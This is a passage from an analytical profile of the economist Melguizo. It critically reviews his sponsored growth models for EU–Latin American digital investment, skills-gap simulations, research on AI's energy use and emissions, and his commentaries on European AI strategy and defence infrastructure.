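| Baseline | none added | – | – | 2.16% |
| Only Europe | $45 billion | 20% | 0.4 million | 2.25% |
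| Complementary finance | $135 billion | 20% | 1.2 million | 2.43% |
| More Digital Alliance | $180 billion | 40% | 10 million | 3.00% |

The third scenario spreads $180 billion over four years, or $45 billion a year, of which $27 billion goes to physical capital and $18 billion to technology. The physical investment is small compared with what the region already invests, and raises growth by only 0.03 percentage points. Aguilar and colleagues put $2.25 billion at about 4% of the region's spending on research and development, so the $18 billion for technology is about a third of that spending. It adds roughly 0.25 points. Together, the two kinds of capital add 0.27 points after rounding. The spillover from technology and skills to efficiency adds another 0.57 points, for a total increase in growth from 2.16% to 3.00%.

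Two thirds of the gain therefore comes from the spillover, which has the weakest evidence. Aguilar and colleagues gave technological capital and skilled labour the same strength in every country because they found no estimates in the literature. Their full description of the model is in an unpublished manuscript.

Their other assumptions also make the result look better. They treat all €45 billion as new money, though they acknowledge that this is debated. They ignore inflation and set one euro equal to one dollar. In the second scenario, they write that other investors add one dollar for each European dollar, but the total of $135 billion requires two dollars.

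The country figures are harder to believe than the regional ones. In the third scenario, the Dominican Republic grows by 8.9% a year and Guatemala by 8.3%, against historical averages of 4.9% and 3.5%. Aguilar and colleagues explain that poorer countries gain most because they start with so little investment. But Guatemala's recorded spending on research is close to zero, so almost any sum looks like an enormous increase, and the Dominican figure is extrapolated from similar countries. The country results also don't match the regional estimate of 0.84 extra points of growth. Weighted by GDP, they imply 1.2 points.

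In the first scenario, the European money alone would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth, even on generous assumptions. This supports the complaint Melguizo had made in Santander.

Aguilar and colleagues recommend a larger and faster programme, with a greater share of the money going to technology and training and much more private investment. They also want governments to focus less on raising revenue from 5G licences and more on getting networks built, and propose shared networks and satellite links for remote areas. Above all, they call for stable, "pro-investment" regulation. The model does not test this last recommendation, because they simply assume in the third scenario that better rules help to attract up to $90 billion of private money. They could have included regulation as a separate factor, but concentrated on technology and skills.

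### How independent was the 2023 study?

The back cover and the prologue both describe the four economists as independent. Jiménez signed the prologue for Telefónica, alongside the director of Fundación Carolina. Dutra-Borges de Almeida repeats the description in *Digital, green and allies*, a post on Telefónica's website.

In their acknowledgements, however, the economists thank two people from each sponsor for their "direction, trust and suggestions" throughout the project. One of the two from Telefónica was Renata Dutra, who wrote that post. The front matter describes the book as a product of the joint programme but does not state how much Telefónica contributed. The economists take sole responsibility for the analysis and opinions, and the book does not present them as Telefónica staff, so "independent" is fair in that limited sense, although the sponsor was involved in the work.

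Telefónica also had a clear interest in the subject, since it builds and sells the networks in which the study recommends more investment. In July 2023, four months before the book came out, the company set out its own position in *EU-Latin America Alliance* (2023), which has chapters on Global Gateway as a source of digital investment and on modernising regulation.

Several passages in the study are close to the industry's case:

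- It singles out "fair share", a proposal by European operators to negotiate payments from the companies that send the most data over their networks. One of the supporting analyses in its bibliography is on Telefónica's website.
- It backs the same rules for the same services, the convergence argument from Melguizo's AT&T days.
- It cites the 60% investment gap from his paper with Jung, without the paper's cautions.
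- It offers Telefónica's own publications as evidence that European companies care about social and environmental sustainability.

None of this makes the growth estimates wrong. The first scenario would not have pleased a sponsor that wanted only praise for Global Gateway, but it also helps Telefónica by turning a modest public programme into an argument for more digital investment and friendlier rules. The regulatory advice deserves more caution than the growth estimates, because readers can check much of the arithmetic behind the estimates.

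In May 2025, Dutra was due to speak in Madrid at a debate on the Digital Alliance moderated by the head of the European Council on Foreign Relations' Madrid office, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *The EU and Latin America-Caribbean in the new international context* (2025). Melguizo had thanked the moderator in the book.

### Skills for 40 million jobs

The second Fundación Carolina study, *Habilidades para la economía digital*, appeared in July 2025. Muñoz, Balmaseda and Melguizo (2025) reused the 2023 model to estimate how better-trained workers would affect growth. Telefónica is not among the sponsors or in the acknowledgements. The main outside partner was Adecco, a staffing company, which helped build a database of the skills workers have and those employers want.

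Muñoz and colleagues divide workers into four groups. "Basic" and "intermediate" workers have no higher education. "Advanced" workers have higher education and soft skills such as negotiation or critical thinking, while "experts" have higher education and technical skills such as programming or data analysis. Muñoz and colleagues estimate that the region needs 35.4 million more advanced workers and 4.8 million more experts. Brazil (almost 16 million) and Mexico (14.3 million) account for most of the shortage of soft skills.

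| Scenario, 2026 to 2030 | Yearly growth | Gain over baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2.50% | – |
| Train only the missing experts | 2.59% | 0.09 points |
| Train only the missing advanced workers | 2.91% | 0.41 points |
| Train both | 3.31% | 0.81 points |
| Train both and invest $90 billion in technology | 3.57% | 1.07 points |

Training both groups yields more than the combined 0.50 points from training each separately. This is because experts in the model come from among the advanced workers, so training only experts leaves fewer people to organise their work. The model also includes a penalty for departing from the best ratio between the two groups, which Muñoz and colleagues put at 2.1 advanced workers per expert. On current trends, the ratio in 2030 would be about 1.5.

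Their main conclusion is that countries should train both groups together, but much of it follows from how their model defines the best ratio, which is the one that exists once employers have all the workers they want. By that definition, filling both gaps reaches the best ratio and filling only one misses it.

The size of the shortage is also uncertain. The database covers seven countries, although the text repeatedly says six, and the Dominican Republic serves as a proxy for Bolivia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua. Adecco earns money by placing and training workers, so it has an interest in a large skills gap. The weakest assumption is that courses in soft skills could fill the gap by turning a quarter of the 141 million intermediate workers expected in 2030 into advanced workers. The advanced group consists of people with higher education, and a course in communication or teamwork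 may not make someone as productive as a graduate. The scenarios include the cost of the extra technology but not the cost of training 35 million people.

The ten recommendations are more practical than the simulations. Muñoz and colleagues want a common list of digital skills for the region, so that certificates from one country mean something in another, and a regular comparison of what schools teach with what employers need. They propose:

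- courses of three to six months in basic digital skills, with priority for older and rural people
- programming in schools, with certified teachers by 2030
- short certificates in new skills for people already in work
- a minimum share of 30% to 40% for women in publicly funded science and technology programmes
- access to supercomputers such as the one in Barcelona, partly to develop language models in Spanish and indigenous languages
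- a regional council on digital governance
- a fund to help small firms train their staff

They suggest paying for all this with "digital development bonds", which would raise public and private money for projects with measurable results. They also suggest that Fundación Carolina, their publisher, could run or coordinate some of the training and skills mapping.

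## ARGIA and his positions on AI, energy and European technology, 2023 to 2026

Melguizo became a partner at ARGIA Green, Tech & Economics in June 2023, according to The Org. That was about a year and a half after AT&T sold Vrio. The June date is plausible because his Santander slides of 26 July 2023 give ARGIA as his affiliation.

Melguizo founded ARGIA with Víctor Muñoz. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) biography *Víctor Muñoz* and Aspen Digital's *Víctor Muñoz* both describe Muñoz as co-founder and partner. An industrial engineer, Muñoz became the Colombian government's first chief information officer in 2018 and led its national policy on AI. In 2021 he moved up to run the president's office, where he coordinated the COVID-19 vaccination plan. For most of that time Melguizo was also in Bogotá, working for a company with business before the same government.

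Manuel Balmaseda has co-written the pair's main reports, but there is no evidence that he belongs to ARGIA. IE University's *Manuel Balmaseda del Campo* lists 16 years as global chief economist of the cement company CEMEX, until 2022, and consulting for international organisations, but does not mention ARGIA. He and Melguizo have written together since their years at BBVA.

ARGIA is a consultancy "on green, tech and economics", according to Melguizo's World Economic Forum profile. His biographies also describe him as an adviser to multilateral organisations on digital and green technology policy, but do not name the firm's clients. The best example of its work is a 2026 report on energy and digital development, published by Fundación Carolina. The economists who wrote it call it the "ARGIA report" in their slides. The firm therefore apparently carries out studies that other institutions publish,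 though it is unclear whether the foundation paid for this one.

Muñoz also invests in technology companies. He has put money into more than 25 start-ups and is an operating partner at EWA VC, a venture capital firm. He could gain from some of the policies he and Melguizo recommend, such as more public and private money for digital technology.

### Think tanks and universities

| Post | Start | Status in 2026 |
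| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior research adviser, TIDE Centre, Oxford University | not stated | current |
| Board member, Centre for Latin America Convergence (CCLATAM) | November 2023 | current |
| Visiting fellow, ECFR | January 2023 | ended |
| Non-resident senior fellow, Inter-American Dialogue | January 2023 | unclear |
| Board member, Universidad del Rosario | not stated | ended |

The start dates come from The Org. Melguizo was still a visiting fellow at ECFR in April 2025, when Sánchez and colleagues published their paper on the EU-LAC Digital Alliance. By mid-2026 the think tank listed him as an alumnus, while Muñoz remained a fellow. The Inter-American Dialogue post appears only in The Org's undated profile, so it may have ended. According to ECFR's biography, Melguizo also advised the European Union's high representative, its top diplomat, on digital diplomacy.

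### Small models for old industries

In late January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a low-cost AI model. Less than a week earlier, President Donald Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States. Melguizo responded in an ECFR commentary, *Deep pockets, DeepSeek, and the EU’s digital drift*, advising Europe to compete in other areas.

He begins by pointing out that Europe has few of the leading technology companies, but has 6 of the 20 largest carmakers by market value and major companies in electricity, aerospace, insurance and pharmaceuticals. These companies built their lead before the digital era and are now losing it. American technology companies have moved into their markets, for example Apple in payments and Amazon in clinics. Melguizo thinks AI could help the European companies grow, and that the data they generate would help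 train it. He cites a McKinsey projection that generative AI could add €680 billion a year worldwide in advanced manufacturing, energy, pharmaceuticals and insurance.

He argues that the EU should therefore stop trying to catch up on AI hardware and infrastructure and invest in small and midsize models for particular industries. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A turbine maker, for instance, could train a small model on its own sensor readings to predict breakdowns. The model could need less data, less computing power and only older chips because it would not have to write essays or computer code.

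DeepSeek's success supports this only in part. Its model was cheap for its abilities, but it was large and general-purpose rather than small and specialised. *Challenging US dominance* (2025), published by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), is closer to Melguizo's view. It raises the possibility that smaller companies, including European ones, could make significant progress with "good enough" models.

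Melguizo also wants more research funding, fewer barriers between national capital markets and more cooperation between start-ups and large technology companies. Despite the call in the subtitle to "go big on industrial AI", he does not say how much to invest.

The most serious objection is that his plan could leave Europe dependent on the companies it hopes to compete with. Melguizo acknowledges that start-ups need the models, computing power and data of big technology firms. A European company that adapts an American model and runs it in an American data centre can lose access to both. Contrary to Melguizo, Csernatoni (2025) argues in *The EU’s AI Power Play* that the EU must develop its own digital infrastructure to secure its technological sovereignty. His plan also depends on specialised models staying competitive. If general-purpose models do the same jobs better, the investment will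 quickly lose value.

Other critics worry more about deregulation. Csernatoni warns that the EU's turn towards it could weaken democratic oversight. IPS Journal's *Europe between DeepSeek and Trump* agrees with Melguizo that Europe cannot win a spending race, but opposes "blanket deregulation" as a response. This criticism applies less to him, because he asks for friendlier enforcement and less variation between member states, not for repeal of the rules.

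He is also optimistic about energy. He writes that AI innovations can cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10%, and that Google used machine learning to cut the energy for cooling its data centres by up to 40%. The first figure is a potential reduction, and the second leaves out the electricity that the computers use. Melguizo took up the computers' electricity use in his next research.

### Does AI raise emissions or lower them?

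In *Can AI grow green?*, published in *Energy Policy*, Melguizo, Katz and Jung Luisardo (2026) compared AI spending with energy use, carbon dioxide emissions and renewable energy in 23 middle- and high-income countries. Melguizo already knew Juan Jung from his years at AT&T and Raúl Katz from Telecom Advisory Services.

The economist Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country grows richer. Later economists applied the idea to pollution and called the pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. Melguizo and his co-authors looked for this curve using the size of a country's AI market per person instead of income.

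They found that AI initially increases energy use and emissions in most countries. Once AI spending passes a turning point, somewhere between $220 and $580 per person, more AI goes with lower emissions and more renewable energy. For a country of 10 million people, that is an AI market of between $2.2 billion and $5.8 billion. Only leaders such as Singapore and the United States have passed the turning point.

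A standard way to estimate such a curve is to include both AI spending and its square:

emissions = a + b × AI + c × AI²

If b is positive and c is negative, emissions rise to a peak where AI = −b / 2c and then fall. With invented values of 8 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar for b and −0.01 for c, the peak is at $400 per person, which is inside the range that Melguizo and his co-authors found.

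| AI market per person | Emissions per person, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| $200 | +1,200 kg |
| $400 | +1,600 kg |
| $500 | +1,500 kg |
| $800 | 0 |

A country that goes from $400 to $500 reduces its emissions by 100 kilograms per person, but still emits 1,500 kilograms more than it would without AI. On a curve of this shape, emissions return to their level without AI only at twice the turning point. So the claim by Melguizo and colleagues that the leading countries are already "benefitting" may be true of each extra dollar but not of AI as a whole.

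It is also doubtful that AI causes the fall. Countries that spend a lot on AI also differ from others in income, industry and energy policy. American emissions began falling in the 2000s, long before heavy spending on AI, largely because gas and renewables replaced coal in power generation. A small country such as Singapore can also buy AI services that run in data centres abroad, so the emissions are counted elsewhere. Statistical controls can reduce these problems, but the falling half of the curve would still rest on a few rich countries.

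Research on the United States alone suggests the opposite. *Data, Power and Emissions* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2025) estimates the environmental impact of AI there. In a column on the spread of AI between 2002 and 2022, Filomena and Gancia report that local growth in AI raised emissions because it increased economic activity and energy use. Power generation also became more carbon-intensive, as plants shifted from renewable to non-renewable sources. This result and the earlier one could both be true if national emissions fell for other reasons, but fell less in the places where AI grew most. Still, the American result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI itself is now making the country's economy cleaner.

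In *Can AI grow green?*, Melguizo and colleagues call for energy plans in national AI strategies, new ways to finance greener AI, less fragmented international governance, and common standards for measuring and reporting AI's energy use. This advice does not depend much on the falling half of the curve. The common standards would also help to settle the dispute.

### The Green Code

Melguizo and Muñoz developed the theme in a 2026 book, *The Green Code: AI+Energy*. Melguizo's 2026 speaker biography for MWC Barcelona gives its subtitle as "How energy efficiencies will decide the digital race". They argue that access to cheap and reliable electricity now helps determine who can build and run AI, alongside chips, data, capital and skills.

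They drew on the book for a talk in Santander on 26 August 2026. Balmaseda, Melguizo and Muñoz (2026), in *Infraestructuras digitales y sostenibilidad 4.0*, the slides for that talk, take three of its "myths" about AI and answer them:

- AI uses little energy because it is "in the cloud". In fact the cloud consists of physical data centres, and training and running models could take up to 4% of the world's electricity by 2030.
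- Only training uses energy. Everyday use can account for more than 60% of a model's total consumption as users and queries multiply.
- Better chips will solve the problem. New chips do more work per watt, but demand grows faster than efficiency.

The last answer is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. If a new chip halves the electricity each query uses and people then make three times as many queries, total consumption rises by half.

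This seems to undercut the subtitle, since efficiency does not save energy if people respond by using more AI. The two ideas are compatible if the aim is to win the race rather than reduce consumption. A country with a fixed supply of electricity gets twice as much computing from it when efficiency doubles. But this is an argument about competitiveness, and the climate benefits very little unless the electricity is clean.

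The partners have also promoted a more speculative route to efficiency. In "From whales to algorithms", an article on Melguizo's author page at Renewable Matter, they suggest that Latin America could lead in AI systems inspired by nature. According to the summary on Latinoamérica21's *Victor Muñoz* page, the region has 60% of global biodiversity but would need better infrastructure, regulation and scientific cooperation. Biodiversity is a weak basis for leadership in this field because engineers anywhere can copy a design from nature, and most of them work near well-funded laboratories.

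### What happens if the electricity runs out

The ARGIA report, *Sostenibilidad 4.0*, adds electricity to the growth model that the economists used in their 2023 and 2025 studies. In those studies, investment in technology always produced output. In the new version, it does so only if there is enough power:

effective technological capital = S^θ × installed technological capital

S is the available share of the electricity that the equipment needs, and θ measures how sensitive the equipment is to a shortage. If a data centre needs 100 units of electricity and gets 80, S is 0.8. In that case, 80% of the capital is productive if θ is 1, and 64% if θ is 2.

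Balmaseda and colleagues compare two futures for Latin America and the Caribbean. In the first, data centre demand gradually rises to 120 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2035, about 5% of the region's consumption and just enough to use up the spare supply. In the second, "Green AI Valley", the region becomes a global hub and attracts a quarter of world demand for advanced computing, or 300 TWh. Demand exceeds the spare supply in 2031.

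With enough electricity, Green AI Valley would raise the region's GDP in 2035 by 15.4% over the baseline. Without enough electricity, it would raise GDP by only 7.6%, the same as a much less ambitious expansion. Balmaseda and colleagues describe the difference of 7.8 percentage points as the cost of failing to build enough power stations.

That result follows closely from the model's assumption that technological capital beyond the electricity limit produces nothing. A larger programme therefore cannot do better than a smaller one that already reaches the limit. Real companies would probably delay a data centre they could not power, or pay for new generating capacity themselves.

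The limit is hard to reconcile with the headline figures. Balmaseda and colleagues put installed capacity in 2024 at 545 gigawatts and peak demand at 233 gigawatts, a gap of 312. Demand of 300 TWh, spread evenly over a year, needs only about 34 gigawatts. Much of the gap must therefore be unusable, which is plausible because solar panels produce nothing at night and dams run low in a drought. The gap is a poor guide to how much reliable supply there is in the right places, which is the figure that matters.

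The 15.4% figure is more doubtful because it relies on the same weakly supported spillover from technology to efficiency as the 2023 study, and that spillover is even less certain for a global hub. A data centre in Brazil that processes queries from Texas may employ few people, and local firms may learn little from it. Its profits, which count towards GDP, may go to foreign owners rather than the region's residents.

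The report also ranks companies in Spain, Portugal and Latin America on their use of energy and water, their emissions and their environmental management. The average score among 958 companies with complete data was 52.5 out of 100. "Digital pioneers" typically scored 75.5 and "digital adopters" 32.5, which Balmaseda and colleagues take as confirming that digitalisation and sustainability reinforce each other. However, they assigned these labels by sector, with finance and non-essential consumer goods and services as pioneers, and energy, materials and basic consumer goods as adopters. The gap therefore mostly reflects differences between industries, such as banks burning less fuel than mines and refineries. The report also finds that renewable generators score 63.1 and other generators 35.4. This result is unsurprising but more solid, because it compares companies in the same business.

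Melguizo appears to have changed his mind about environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. In "Deep pockets" he wrote that companies with high ESG ratings perform as well as others, "if not better", in the medium to long term. By August 2026 he and his co-authors held that the evidence does not show a systematic effect on profitability, largely because the ratings are inconsistent. They now propose simpler measures that focus on energy, digital technology and transparency.

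### Digital systems for European defence

In 2025 Melguizo told Europe not to chase the leaders on AI infrastructure. In 2026 he and Muñoz argued in ECFR's *Code, clouds, satellite* that Europe must control some of that infrastructure for military reasons. The PubAffairs Bruxelles reprint names both of them.

European governments are spending heavily on weapons, but the United States supplied 58% of the arms that European NATO members imported between 2021 and 2025. Melguizo and Muñoz do not object to this in itself. Replacing the American arms industry would take many years and more money than Europe has. They would let Europe rely on allies for things it can replace, but "never for what can be switched off".

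They apply the rule to four areas. Europe should have its own satellite navigation and timing, because weapons are useless if they cannot determine their position. It needs secure communications, partly through IRIS², the EU's planned satellite constellation. It should control the computing power and cloud systems that its forces use. It can import ordinary drone parts from several trusted suppliers, but should control the drones' design, software and encrypted data links.

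To achieve this, they want the EU to fund these systems jointly, so that 27 governments do not each buy their own. They want contracts to require that equipment can exchange data, so that a Polish radar can pass a target to a German interceptor. They also recommend military standards for the parts of IRIS² that armies will use, air defence for important data centres, and permanent joint procurement and testing with Ukraine, which updates its drones and software in weeks.

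The article's opening examples are not the best evidence for the rule. Iranian drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and Russia has jammed satellite navigation over Europe. Both are attacks by adversaries, and European ownership would not have prevented either. Europe already has its own navigation satellites, Galileo, and jammers can drown out their signals too. A better example is a case in which an ally cut off access. *European Autonomy in Space*, a paper from the German research institute SWP, reports that the Trump administration withheld satellite data from Ukrainian forces in the spring of 2025 to push Ukraine into negotiations.

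The rule's main weakness is that it separates hardware from software too neatly. Melguizo and Muñoz accept American fighter jets if contracts guarantee supply and the jets contain no software that Washington could disable. But a modern fighter needs its maker's updates and spare parts for decades, so few would meet these conditions. Sellers can also weaken a weapon before delivery. ECFR's *Get over your X* cites Trump's announcement that allies would receive a downgraded version of the F-47 fighter. Applying the rule strictly would exclude many of the imports that Melguizo and Muñoz want to allow, but loosening it would leave Europe exposed.

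Melguizo and Muñoz also neither estimate the cost of the items on their list nor rank them, so the list would not help a government that could afford only half of it decide what to buy. An opinion article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, which likewise rejects full autonomy, argues that copying the full American or Chinese range of capabilities would take decades. Its list is shorter than Melguizo and Muñoz's because it proposes "allied autonomy", in which Europe guarantees only basic functions such as secure communications and navigation.

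The change from 2025 is smaller than it looks, because an army cannot tolerate some interruptions that a carmaker can. Still, to build secure military computing, Europe would need some of the hardware and infrastructure that Melguizo had advised it not to prioritise.

### Regulation and the risks he writes about

Melguizo's advice on AI regulation is mostly to make rules easier to follow. In "Deep pockets" he recommends "pro-innovation" enforcement and regulatory sandboxes, which he had already proposed for telecommunications in 2018. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already required member states to set up sandboxes, so he was mainly asking for good use of existing law.

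He is more willing to impose conditions where energy is involved. The August 2026 slides present Brazil's Redata scheme as a model. It gives data centres tax incentives only if they meet verifiable standards for renewable electricity and water use and invest in local research. The slides also recommend a single office for permits, as in Chile's national plan for data centres, and efficiency criteria in public purchasing. Companies would get faster approval and public money in return for proving their environmental performance.

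Melguizo's partner Víctor Muñoz wrote "Operation regulation", an ECFR article on AI rules in Latin America, without him. It appears among the publications on Muñoz's website.

Neither of Melguizo's ECFR commentaries discusses catastrophic risk from AI or the possibility of people losing control of advanced systems. The danger in the first is that Europe falls behind, and in the second that an enemy or an unreliable ally disables European systems. The defence article recommends more computing power and better software for drones but does not discuss how much autonomy drones should have, even though Melguizo was advising governments on UNESCO's Recommendation, which says that people must remain responsible for what AI systems do.
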